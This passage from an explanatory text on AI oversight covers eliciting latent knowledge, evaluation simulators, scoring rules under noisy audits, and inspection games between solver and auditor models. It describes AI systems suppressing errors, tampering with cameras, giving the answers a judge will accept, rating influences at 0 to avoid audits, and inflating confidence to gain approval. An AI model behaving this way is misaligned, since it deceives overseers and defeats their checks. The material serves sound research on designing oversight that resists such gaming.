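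In the remaining case, the agent kept hiding errors because the feedback lacked information the method needed. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Ratings of successful logs therefore reveal only an average over the two possibilities, and no number of ratings can show how much the evaluator objects to suppressing errors. A reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can fit all of the feedback perfectly.

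Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model the evaluator's beliefs more realistically. They describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video praised a simulated hand that was in front of the ball and only appeared to grasp it. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat their praise as praise for grasping and train the robot to do that.

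This method identifies what the evaluator values if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between observations to separate the effects of all the features. If two features always appear together in those beliefs, feedback can't show which one matters. No one has a full list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations instead. Their work is theoretical, and they did not test this proposal.

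### Eliciting latent knowledge

Evaluators could also ask the AI system about the events they didn't see. This helps only if the system answers honestly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem of training it to do so. They imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to look for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is going on.

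A model that predicts the footage well may represent the tampering internally, as *latent knowledge*, because the tampering explains the images. Developers could train it to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct, but this would reward two different ways of answering equally. The model could be a "direct translator", which reports what it represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but if the cameras show a fake scene, the human simulator describes that scene as real.

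Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, circles represent facts about the world, squares represent an agent's decisions, diamonds represent its reward, and arrows show what influences what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent knows that fact when it decides.

The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the readings, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each of them. But it has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no measurement of sunshine. They can check an answer about temperature against the reading, but they can judge an answer about sunshine only by guessing themselves.

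### When rewarding truth also rewards honesty

If a judge never makes mistakes and rewards only true answers, the AI system does best by answering honestly, because its expected reward for an answer rises with the probability it assigns to that answer being true.

Honest answers are also true if the system has enough information and an accurate enough model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He ignores their signals, which are in fact perfect, and so gives an honest but false ruling. The proof that sufficiently capable systems avoid such mistakes relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that can adapt well to every change in its environment must have learned how the environment works. For example, if the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a capable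 weather reporter that knows this will estimate the wind from the other readings.

With a fallible judge, the expected reward for an answer is the probability that the judge agrees with it. Suppose the weather reporter thinks that there is a 70% chance that the sky is overcast and a 30% chance that it is sunny, and the judge guesses correctly 80% of the time in either case, with errors at random. The answer "overcast" then earns

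0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62,

and "sunny" earns 0.38. Random errors bring the two rewards closer together but don't change which is higher, so honesty still pays.

Now suppose the judge assumes every warm day is sunny. On a warm day with heavy rain, the system may be 90% sure the sky is overcast but 95% sure the judge will say "sunny". The answer "sunny" earns 0.95, and the honest answer earns 0.05. Friedl and colleagues call it a *learnable mistake* when, given what the system observes, the answer most likely to be true differs from the one the judge is most likely to give.

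If the judge makes any learnable mistake in training, every system that maximises the training reward is provably dishonest. Such a system is an *evaluation simulator*, which always gives the answer it expects the judge to accept. Most of its answers may still be honest, because the judge may usually be right. The result depends on perfect optimisation. If a learnable mistake affects one question in a thousand, a system that ignores the mistake loses at most 0.001 in average reward, and real training may never correct such a small loss.

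### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues' main theorem applies when the training reward depends on whether the system's answer matches a judge's best guess. That guess must always be right in training but wrong in at least one situation outside training. The training method must also be *indifferent* between systems that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these conditions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

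In the proof, a system can have either of two goals, giving true answers or giving answers that match the judge's. The judge is always right in training, so the same answers achieve both goals. A system that tries to match the judge therefore earns the maximum reward, and a training method that favors neither goal may produce such a system. When the judge would be wrong, this system gives the judge's answer even though it knows that answer is wrong.

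For example, developers might train a model to say whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels, which are all accurate. Later they show it code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest model would report the flaw, while an evaluation simulator would call the code correct. Both models fit the training data equally well.

The theorem shows that developers who choose between systems only by how well their answers score can't be sure of getting an honest one, even with perfect feedback in training. It doesn't show that evaluation simulators are likely or that honest systems are rare. More training data can still help, because a judge who is reliable in more situations leaves fewer in which evaluation simulators and honest systems differ.

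The conclusion follows almost at once from the fourth premise, that training is indifferent and could produce any system with a perfect score, together with the assumption that an evaluation simulator has a perfect score. The abstract goes further than the theorem by ruling out certainty for every feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour, even though such a method need not be indifferent. Gradient descent might reliably favour direct translators, for instance because reporting what the model already represents is simpler than also modelling a judge, or it might just as well favour simulators. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what developers know, so better knowledge of these tendencies could make the premise false.

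The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues recommend research on feedback based on those workings. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* found that simple probes of a model's internals could usually recover its knowledge even when its output was false.

The formal model simplifies the problem by assuming that developers and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for both. In practice, an advanced system may have no concept that matches the one in the question, and it is then unclear what an honest answer would be.

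Eliciting latent knowledge is also a harder goal than meeting the audit condition, because it requires a system to stay honest in use, when an answer may bring no reward or penalty. The audit condition covers only when honesty earns more reward on reports that an overseer rewards and might check.

### Training methods that try to favour honesty

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to make an honest system the more likely result of training by adding a second, honest persona that reviews a model's answers. If someone who saw only the answers could have written the training reviews, the model would most easily learn to imitate that reviewer. The researchers therefore generate the reviews with an outside model that has more information. It sees two sets of instructions, one of which introduces a bias, and knows which answer came from which. Imitating a reviewer who sees only the answers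 no longer fits the data, but imitating this better-informed reviewer does, so the data still don't distinguish honesty from imitation.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and conditions the model on that quality. After training, developers can ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. The method is meant to teach the model how answers change as oversight improves, so that it can extend the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training. But a model that simulates the best evaluator from its training would fit the same data, so the method depends on which of these two ways of generalising training tends to produce.

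## Paying for honest probabilities when outcomes and audits are noisy

So far, the coding agent could only admit failure or claim success. It could also state the probability that its repair works, which the overseer could later compare with the outcome. However, an obvious scoring rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose the overseer penalizes the agent by the distance between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that is 90% sure then loses 0.18 on average by saying 0.9, but only 0.10 by saying 1.

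### The Brier score

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for probability reports under which stating one's real probability maximises the expected payment. The best-known example is the Brier score, from a 1950 article on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier, which squares the distance. With r for the report and y for the outcome, the agent receives

−(r − y)².

An agent whose real probability is p expects an average of

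−(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The agent can't change the last term, so it does best by reporting r = p. If it is 90% sure, it loses 0.09 on average by reporting 0.9 and 0.10 by reporting either 0.8 or 1.

### When the record of the outcome is sometimes wrong

An overseer usually pays according to a record of the outcome, such as a test result or a judge's verdict. Suppose the record is wrong with probability e, whichever way the outcome went. It then shows a success with probability

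p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p,

and this is the number that the Brier score now rewards. With e = 0.1, an agent that is 90% sure does best by reporting 0.82.

As long as e is below one half, a higher belief still leads to a higher report, so an overseer who only ranks repairs by confidence gets the same ranking. But the reports no longer match the agent's beliefs. The agent reports at most 0.9 even when it is certain a repair will work, and an overseer who deploys only repairs rated 0.85 or higher would reject one that is 90% likely to work.

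The two kinds of error can also have different rates. If failures are recorded as successes at rate ρ⁺ and successes as failures at rate ρ⁻, the best report is ρ⁺ + Jp, with J defined as before. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the best report for a system that believes success has probability 0.9 is 0.73.

An overseer who knows the rates could convert each report back into a belief. This works only if the agent has fully adapted to the errors. With e = 0.1, the conversion turns 0.82 into 0.9, but it turns an honest 0.9 into 1. It is safer to correct the payment, as Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) do with *surrogate scoring rules*. Let S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) be the ordinary scores for a success and a failure. The corrected payments are

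record shows success: [(1 − ρ⁺) × S(r, 1) − ρ⁻ × S(r, 0)] / J

record shows failure: [(1 − ρ⁻) × S(r, 0) − ρ⁺ × S(r, 1)] / J.

This applies the backward correction for yes-or-no rewards to a whole score. If the agent reports 0.9 and both error rates are 0.1, it gets 0.09 for a recorded success and −0.91 for a recorded failure.

| What really happened | Average corrected payment | Brier score with a perfect record |
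|---|---|---|
| Repair works | 0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.91 = −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Repair fails | 0.1 × 0.09 − 0.9 × 0.91 = −0.81 | −0.81 |

The averages match for every report, so honest reporting again earns the most on average. This works only if J isn't zero and the overseer knows both error rates, because wrong estimates bring the distortion back. Suppose both error rates are 10%. If the overseer assumes 5%, an agent that is 90% sure earns the most by reporting about 86%. If the overseer assumes 20%, any agent that is more than 87.5% sure earns the most by claiming certainty.

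Like the correction for yes-or-no rewards, this one assumes that errors depend only on the true outcome.

### Choosing what to check

Some noise leaves the best report unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked five language models to answer questions and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. In a question about hiring, the parts might include the candidates' race and gender, their experience and the job's requirements. To check a rating, a program replaced the rated part three times and recorded how often the answer changed.

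If a part has a true influence t of 0.5, three replacements can't show exactly that, but the results average 0.5 over many checks. With n replacements, a rating of r loses on average

(r − t)² + t(1 − t)/n.

The noise adds the second term, which doesn't depend on the rating, so r = t is still best. Flipped outcomes are different because they change the average itself.

The second term still penalizes an honest model whenever the program checks a part whose influence is neither 0 nor 1. This becomes a problem when the ratings determine which parts get checked. Each replacement takes another call to the model, so the program can't check everything, and it seems sensible to concentrate on the parts the model rates as important. Under *proportional auditing*, the probability of checking a part is proportional to its share of the total rating. A model can then avoid checks by giving low ratings,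 and it receives no penalty if it rates everything 0.

Zhang and colleagues computed the best ratings for a simulated agent, using influences measured on 4,000 answers. Under proportional auditing, the agent wrongly rated 36.9% of parts at 0 and rated the other 63.1% accurately. The accurately rated parts probably had no influence, and if so, the agent had rated every influential part at 0. When the researchers added a bonus for each checked part with a positive rating, the agent exaggerated the influence of the same share of parts, 63.1%. When the audit probabilities didn't depend on the ratings, all its ratings were accurate.

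The remedy is to reserve some audits for checks that ignore the ratings. In the simulation, a 10% floor on these checks restored accuracy to about 98% without increasing the audit budget. Two other proper scoring rules gave nearly the same result.

But a 10% floor isn't always enough. The theorem behind the floor compares honest ratings only with rating everything 0, and the researchers looked for partial distortions numerically. A small example shows that partial distortions can do better than honest ratings. Suppose one part of the input always changes the answer (t = 1) and another changes it half the time (t = 0.5). The program has a budget of one check per answer, with three replacements, and a 10% floor.

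| Ratings for the two parts | Chance of checking the second part | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 0.35 | 0.029 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.067 |

Honesty does better than rating everything 0, as the theorem implies, but hiding only the second part does better still. The floor would have to exceed about 18% to make hiding that part worse than honesty, and slight understatement would do better than honesty at any floor below 100%.

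The real models responded strongly to these incentives when the prompt listed the expected reward for each set of ratings. They nearly always chose to rate everything 0 under proportional auditing, and to be honest when audits did not depend on the ratings. When the prompt described only the audit policy, they chose the honest option much less often. This offers limited reassurance to an overseer who uses such a rule in training, because training could reinforce low ratings anyway.

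Models can also give false ratings without any incentive to do so. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had done badly on the math questions in an interview and John had done well, and answered that John was good at math. Changing the candidates' identities changed its answer, yet it had rated the influence of identity at 0. It may not have known what influenced its answer, so the rating was untruthful but not necessarily dishonest. Because the rating was 0, proportional auditing would never have checked it.

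### Weighting audited scores

Dividing each audited score by its audit probability removes the incentive to avoid audits. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use this method where several agents state their confidence and a platform selects some of their contributions. If the platform audits a report with probability q, it pays score/q after an audit and nothing otherwise. For example, if it audits one report in ten, it pays ten times the score for each audited report. The average payment is q × score/q, which equals the score.

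Zhou and colleagues fix q before the agent reports. The average is also correct when q depends on the report, as long as the overseer divides by the probability actually used, that probability is never zero, and the selection doesn't otherwise depend on the outcome. In the example with two parts, honest ratings would lose 0.083 on average and hiding the second part would lose 0.333, however small the floor. The floor is still necessary because without it a part rated 0 would never be audited, and no weight could correct for that.

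Weighting makes each payment more erratic, with variance growing roughly in proportion to 1/q. An agent that is 90% sure loses an extra 0.01 on average by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.9. If the overseer audits every report, the agent has to try each value about 3,600 times before this difference is twice the typical chance error. If the overseer audits one report in ten, the agent needs about 42,500 tries of each value. Only about 4,250 of those are audited, so the agent needs roughly the same number of audits but many more reports.

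Adding a constant to the score can make this much worse. Zhou and colleagues use the score 1 − (r − y)², which creates the same incentives as the ordinary Brier score. With sparse audits, however, the added 1 becomes 10 on an audited report and 0 on all the others, so the agent would need about 630,000 tries to detect the same difference.

### When agents want a high number

An agent whose report determines its pay or permissions gains from a high rating, whereas the models in Zhang and colleagues' study gained nothing from one in itself. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies this problem through a home exam. Students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and can lie freely to get a higher grade, but the teacher can retest some of them in class. Honesty must be each student's best policy whatever the others do, and an honest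 student must never get less than their true score. The teacher wants few retests and a small *bias*, the average amount by which honest students' grades exceed their true scores.

If a retest reveals the true score exactly, the best mechanism uses a cutoff c. Students who report c or less get a grade of c and no retest. The teacher retests anyone who reports a higher score r with probability

(r − c) / (r + m),

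where −m is the lowest grade allowed. Students keep the grade they reported unless a retest contradicts it, in which case they get −m.

For example, with c = 0.5 and m = 0, a claim of 0.9 leads to a retest 44% of the time. A student who makes that claim falsely gets 0.9 the other 56% of the time, for an average of 0.5. Under the formula, a student who lies above the cutoff always gets exactly c on average, and honest students always get at least c.

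The table shows the trade-off when true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Cutoff c | Bias | Share retested if the lowest grade is 0 | Share retested if the lowest grade is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |

Meir and colleagues prove that no other mechanism that meets their requirements can improve on this trade-off. The trade-off improves when scores are closer together. With the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, retesting 20% of students would keep the bias below 0.05 without any negative grades.

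Noise makes the problem much harder because a mismatch no longer proves that a student lied. A student with a true score of 0.6 might get 0.5 on a retest through bad luck. The researchers therefore guarantee honest students their true score only on average. Suppose the teacher applies a proper scoring rule to the retested students and gives everyone else the grade they reported, plus a constant. Meir and colleagues prove that this keeps students honest only if the teacher retests all of them.

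Their simplest solution retests each student with a probability equal to the report r. Students who escape a retest get r + ¼, and the rest get 2s − ¾, where s is the retest score. If s averages the true score t, a student's average grade is

r(2t − ¾) + (1 − r)(r + ¼) = ¼ + t² − (r − t)².

This is the Brier penalty plus terms that the student can't change, so the student does best by reporting honestly. A student with a true score of 0.6 gets 0.61 on average by reporting 0.6, and 0.52 by reporting 0.9.

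With evenly spread scores, the teacher retests half the students and the bias is 1/12, or about 0.083. If retests were exact, the cutoff mechanism could achieve the same bias and the same lowest grade, −¾, by retesting only 11% of students. More elaborate versions of the noisy mechanism reduce the bias but require more retests or harsher penalties. Meir and colleagues have not shown that these versions are the best possible. They conjecture that if negative grades are not allowed, the teacher can do no better than choose at random between retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks.

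The teacher doesn't need to know how much retest scores vary, only that they are right on average. But if the retest is a single pass-or-fail task and the marker records the wrong result 10% of the time, a student with a 0.9 chance of passing does best by reporting 0.82, as with the Brier score.

Students who report higher scores are more likely to be retested, much like agents who make higher reports under proportional auditing. But this doesn't lead students to understate their scores, because a lower report also means a lower grade when there is no retest. Whether an overseer should check high claims more often therefore depends on what the agent gains from a high claim.

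### When the report also decides approval

Overseers often use an agent's stated probability to decide whether it may act. The agent then has two reasons to care about its report: it affects both the agent's accuracy score and whether the agent gets permission. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask how an overseer should set the approval rule when the scoring rule is already fixed.

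Let v be the value of approval to the agent, in the same units as the Brier penalty. An agent with belief p who reports r expects

v × (chance of approval after r) − (r − p)²,

leaving out the term that it can't change. In their running example, the overseer benefits from approving any action with at least a 40% chance of success, and v is 0.09.

Suppose the overseer takes reports at face value and approves those of 0.4 or more. Exaggerating by up to 0.3 lowers an agent's expected accuracy payment by at most 0.09, so every agent with a belief above 0.1 reports at least 0.4 and gets approval. The accuracy payment is too weak here because its penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so an agent just below the threshold loses almost nothing by reporting 0.4 and gains the full benefit of approval.

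Under a gentler rule, the overseer might approve each action with a probability equal to the report. An agent's best report is then p + v/2, or p + 0.045, unless it is nearly certain of success, so the overseer can subtract 0.045 to recover the agent's belief. But an agent with a 20% chance of success still gets approval about a quarter of the time, and one with a 90% chance is sometimes refused.

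Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict is unavoidable with the tools the overseer has. Reports stay truthful only if every report has the same chance of approval, in which case they can't inform the decision. Any linear rule fails to separate good actions from bad ones. The rule that leads to the best decisions therefore always makes some agents misreport.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show that an agent doesn't need to plan this. For one class of policies, they prove that policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, can't settle on calibrated reports if autonomy carries any reward. They trace the conflict to earlier work on decisions that depend on forecasts, where Chen and colleagues (2014) restored honesty by giving every option some chance of being chosen and weighting scores by the inverse of that chance, much like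 the weighting of sparse audits. Lovén and colleagues note that this remedy isn't available when the agent values the approval itself, because the overseer can't reweight that benefit.

### Setting the bar higher

Lovén and Tarkoma propose that the overseer accept the exaggeration and allow for it by approving only reports at or above a *reserve*. The reserve is the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would lose as much by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. Under the Brier score, the reserve is 0.4 + √v, which is 0.7 in the example.

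| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| 0.39 | 0.096 | 0.39 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.7 | Approve |
| 0.8 | None | 0.8 | Approve |

Every decision is the one the overseer would have made knowing the agent's belief. Other proper scoring rules need a different reserve but work equally well, and the overseer doesn't need to know how common each belief is. The chance of approval doesn't have to jump suddenly either. In the example, it could rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7.

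The overseer has to know v, which for an AI system depends on its training. If v is really 0.16, agents with beliefs as low as 0.3 will claim 0.7 and get approval. If it is 0.04, agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.5 won't find it worthwhile to claim 0.7, and the overseer will wrongly refuse them. Once v exceeds 0.36, an agent at the break-even point loses less by claiming certainty than it gains from approval. The overseer can still keep out every agent below that point by approving only a share 0.36/v of reports of 1 and refusing all other reports.

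Errors in the recorded outcome also change the right reserve. If 10% of records are wrong and the overseer doesn't correct the score, the right reserve in the example is 0.72. The model also assumes that the agent receives a score for every report, including reports on actions the overseer refuses. But a refused action may never happen, and then there is no outcome to score.

An agent that believes a probability is 0.5 but reports 0.7 is dishonest, even though the decision is correct. The exaggeration does harm only if someone also uses the number for something else, such as when a doctor reads it as a patient's risk, an insurer bases a premium on it, or someone averages it with other inflated forecasts. In those cases, the overseer has to remove the agent's reason for exaggerating.

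Zhou and colleagues try to remove the incentive to exaggerate by subtracting the value of being selected from the agent's payment, leaving only the accuracy score. They first showed that language model agents do exaggerate in practice. When the agents learned that only the most confident would be selected and rewarded, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of those that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of those that could cross still did.

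In a further test, a tool showed each agent the expected payoff of every possible report. With a Brier score alone, reports differed from the agents' earlier stated beliefs by 0.325 on average. Cancelling the selection benefit reduced this difference to 0.007 and the share of reports that crossed the cutoff from 75.3% to 2.1%. This shows that the agents can follow the incentive when they see the payoffs, but it does not show that they would discover it themselves.

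The platform also has to know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. If it underestimates that value by b, and the accuracy score has a weight of 1, any agent less than √b below the cutoff still gains by exaggerating. An error of only 0.0025 gives every agent less than 0.05 below the cutoff a reason to exaggerate.

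## When the auditor also needs a reason to look

The audit rules so far assume that the auditor properly carries out every audit the overseer orders. But the auditor may be a person with limited time, or a second AI model with its own habits from training. If auditing takes effort and is rewarded only when it uncovers a problem, the audit rate will depend on how many problems there are to find.

### Deterrence and the inspection game

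The economic theory of deterrence goes back to *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968), which analyses crime as an economic choice. An offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Society sets the punishment and, through its spending on police and courts, influences the chance of conviction. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that, because fighting crime is also costly, the best policy aims for the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss. The condition q × J × D > G follows the same reasoning, so an overseer who raises the penalty D can manage with fewer audits.

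Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that this treats the police like the weather. When you decide whether to go out without an umbrella, you can take the chance of rain as given, because rain doesn't depend on what people do. A driver deciding whether to speed can't take the chance of meeting a patrol as given, because the police would rather not patrol a road where nobody speeds. Tsebelis called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

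His alternative is the *inspection game*. Drivers prefer to speed only when the police aren't patrolling, and the police, because patrolling takes effort, prefer to patrol only when drivers are speeding. No fixed pair of choices can last. If the police patrol, drivers slow down, so the police stop patrolling. Drivers then speed again, and the police come back.

In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, and each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options. The rate of speeding therefore depends on the police's payoffs, and the rate of patrols on the drivers' payoffs. A higher fine leads to fewer patrols and the same amount of speeding. Tsebelis shows that policies that make obeying the law more rewarding have the same result.

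### The solver and the auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to a pair of AI models. A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answer. An answer is "aligned" if it is what the overseer wants and "misaligned" if, for example, it is persuasive but wrong. For the coding agent, admitting failure would be aligned and falsely claiming success would be misaligned.

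Let a be the probability that the solver's answer is aligned and q the probability of an audit. In the basic version, audits always reach the right verdict. The solver gets a standard reward R unless an audit finds a misaligned answer, which costs it D. A misaligned answer also brings an extra gain G, since ordinary training may favour plausible guesses over admissions of uncertainty. The solver's expected reward is

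R + (1 − a) × G − q × (1 − a) × D.

Raising a by a small amount changes this in proportion to

qD − G,

which Agarwal and colleagues call the solver's *deterrence margin*. Training pushes the solver towards aligned answers when the margin is positive and away from them when it is negative.

The auditor earns C for catching a misaligned answer, loses F for a false alarm, meaning a challenge to an aligned answer, and pays K for every audit. It expects

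q × [(1 − a) × C − a × F − K].

The expression in brackets is the *audit margin*, which can also be written as

C − K − a × (C + F).

It falls as a rises, because a better-behaved solver leaves less to catch. Setting both margins to zero gives the equilibrium:

a = (C − K) / (C + F) and q = G / D.

With a catch reward of 4, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm cost of 1, the audit margin is 3 − 5a, so 60% of answers are aligned. This share does not depend on the penalty D. If G is 1 and D is 5, as for the coding agent, the auditor audits 20% of answers.

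### What a larger penalty does

Suppose the overseer doubles the penalty to 10. At the old audit rate of 20%, the solver's margin rises from zero to 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the solver starts to give more aligned answers. Once 80% of them are aligned, the auditor's margin is 3 − 5 × 0.8 = −1. Each audit now leaves the auditor worse off on average, so the auditor checks fewer answers. When the audit rate drops below 10%, the solver's margin turns negative and misaligned answers become more common again. Both margins are zero only when the auditor checks 10% of answers and 60% are aligned.

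| Change | Penalty D | Catch reward C | Audit rate | Aligned answers | Misaligned and not audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Double the penalty | 10 | 4 | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| Quadruple the penalty | 20 | 4 | 5% | 60% | 38% |
| Raise the catch reward | 5 | 9 | 20% | 80% | 16% |

The larger penalties leave the overseer slightly worse off, because more of the misaligned answers go unnoticed. Raising the auditor's catch reward does reduce misconduct, but the reward needed is large. It would have to be 199 for 99% of answers to be aligned.

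The best outcome for an overseer is aligned answers with no audits. With these payoffs, that can be an equilibrium only if G is zero, because an unaudited solver otherwise gains by misbehaving.

Learning systems also seem unlikely to settle at the mixed equilibrium. Tsebelis argued that even short-sighted players, who switch to whatever has been working better, would support it. But Agarwal and colleagues cite later proofs that some common learning rules cycle instead, and that equilibria of this kind can't be stable under them. Misconduct and audits would then rise and fall in turn, and a low rate of misconduct might only mean that the auditor was about to audit less. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also looks beyond the equilibrium, and proposes that the paradox can be resolved by modelling how behaviour changes in a finite population.

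### When the verdict is noisy

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues let a fallible judge decide the outcome of each audit. The judge could be a person, a trusted model or a debate between models. The judge's errors shrink the solver's margin to qJD − G, so the equilibrium audit rate becomes G / (J × D), the same threshold as for an overseer who fixes the audit rate. They also consider a solver that, with probability ε, gets the opposite of what it intended, which divides the required rate by a further 1 − 2ε. For a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, slips in one answer out of ten would raise the required rate from 29% to 36%.

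The auditor's reward depends on the judge's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. The auditor gets C whenever the judge finds fault with an answer and loses F whenever the judge clears one. With the payoffs above, auditing is worthwhile if the judge finds fault in more than 40% of audits. A judge that misses more errors gives the auditor less reason to audit. If the TPR drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the aligned share in equilibrium falls from 57% to 40%. If both the TPR and the FPR are below 0.4, auditing is never worthwhile, however badly the solver behaves.

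A judge who raises false alarms has the opposite effect under this payment rule, since the auditor earns as much from a wrongful verdict as from a real catch. False alarms weaken the auditor's motive only if the auditor has to pay for them. Suppose that the overseer eventually learns which answers were really wrong, pays 4 only for real catches, and charges 1 for each aligned answer that the judge wrongly faults. The audit margin is then

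4 × (1 − a) × TPR − a × FPR − 1.

The table compares the two payment rules for a judge with a TPR of 0.8.

| Judge's FPR | J | Audit rate needed to deter the solver | Aligned answers if pay follows the verdict | Aligned answers if pay follows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 29% | 57% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 80% | 63% |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 57% | 100% | 60% |

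The 100% is less of a success than it looks, because an auditor with this judge gains from auditing every answer, even when all of them are aligned. The judge then wrongly faults 45% of them, and the solver loses 2.25 on average despite behaving well. Agarwal and colleagues consider such an outcome undesirable because so many audits take a lot of resources.

### Keeping the auditor attentive

Tsebelis's result depends on an auditor who is free to stop auditing, so an overseer can avoid that result by programming the audits in advance. Under the original payment rule, however, the auditor would lose 2 on each audit once every answer was aligned, so the overseer would have to pay it for auditing, whatever it found. A human reviewer or a trained model might then audit without checking carefully.

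Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol for this problem, which they have analysed only in part and not tested. The auditor reads every answer and flags those it classifies as wrong. The judge receives all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. Neither the auditor nor the answering model can predict which unflagged answers will be sampled. If the judge finds an error that the auditor passed, the overseer can penalise both models, so the auditor now risks a penalty when it leaves an error unflagged.

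For the solver, the audit rate now depends on whether the answer is aligned. Let q_M be the chance that a misaligned answer reaches the judge and q_A the chance that an aligned one does. Aligned answers are the better policy if

(q_M × TPR − q_A × FPR) × D > G.

Suppose the auditor flags 70% of misaligned answers and 20% of aligned ones, and the judge also reviews a tenth of the unflagged answers. Then q_M is 0.73 and q_A is 0.28, and with the judge from before (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.1) the left side is 2.78, above the gain of 1. If the auditor flags nothing, both rates fall to 0.1 and the left side drops to 0.35, below the gain. Random review can expose an auditor that doesn't look, but at this rate it can't deter the solver without the auditor's help.

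The threat to the auditor also weakens as the solver improves. If only 1% of answers are misaligned, a 10% review will expose a silent auditor's mistake about eight times in 10,000 answers. Agarwal and colleagues mention a remedy from economics. David Rahman showed that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations to test it. Planted errors give the auditor something to find even when the solver makes no mistakes. In the basic model, with a perfect judge, planting errors in one in ten answers would keep audits worthwhile if the catch reward were at least 19. This works only if the auditor can't tell planted errors from real ones.

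### Two coding models in training

Agarwal and colleagues tested a different remedy, which changes the rewards during training. Both the solver and the auditor were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model. The solver received a programming task and either wrote a Python solution or abstained. The auditor then read the solution and either wrote a single test that a buggy program should fail, or abstained. Running the code showed whether the solution was correct and whether the auditor's test had exposed a bug. The researchers instructed the solver to abstain if it couldn't produce a reliable solution, so submitting code implied that the code was reliable. They counted every incorrect submission as a hallucination.

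Training used 3,609 tasks and ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 updates to the solver followed by 75 to the auditor. After each round, a separate program called the controller scored the pair's results on other tasks. It gave 1 point for a correct solution that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a bug that the auditor caught, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an uncaught bug.

The controller then chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. One set raised the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7, and another penalised both models more heavily for uncaught bugs. The controller used *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random score around each option's recent average and picks the option with the highest score. The scores vary more for options the controller has tried less often lately, so it keeps returning to them.

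The researchers compared this with three baselines. Two trained both models with fixed rewards, one using the controller's default values and the other using only 0 and 1. The third trained only the solver, with the same total number of updates. Before training, 64.25% of the solver's responses on 200 validation tasks were hallucinations.

| Training method | Hallucinations at the end |
|---|---|
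| Adaptive rewards | 41.0% |
| Fixed default rewards | 60.0% |
| Fixed 0-or-1 rewards | 63.25% |
| Solver alone | 63.25% |

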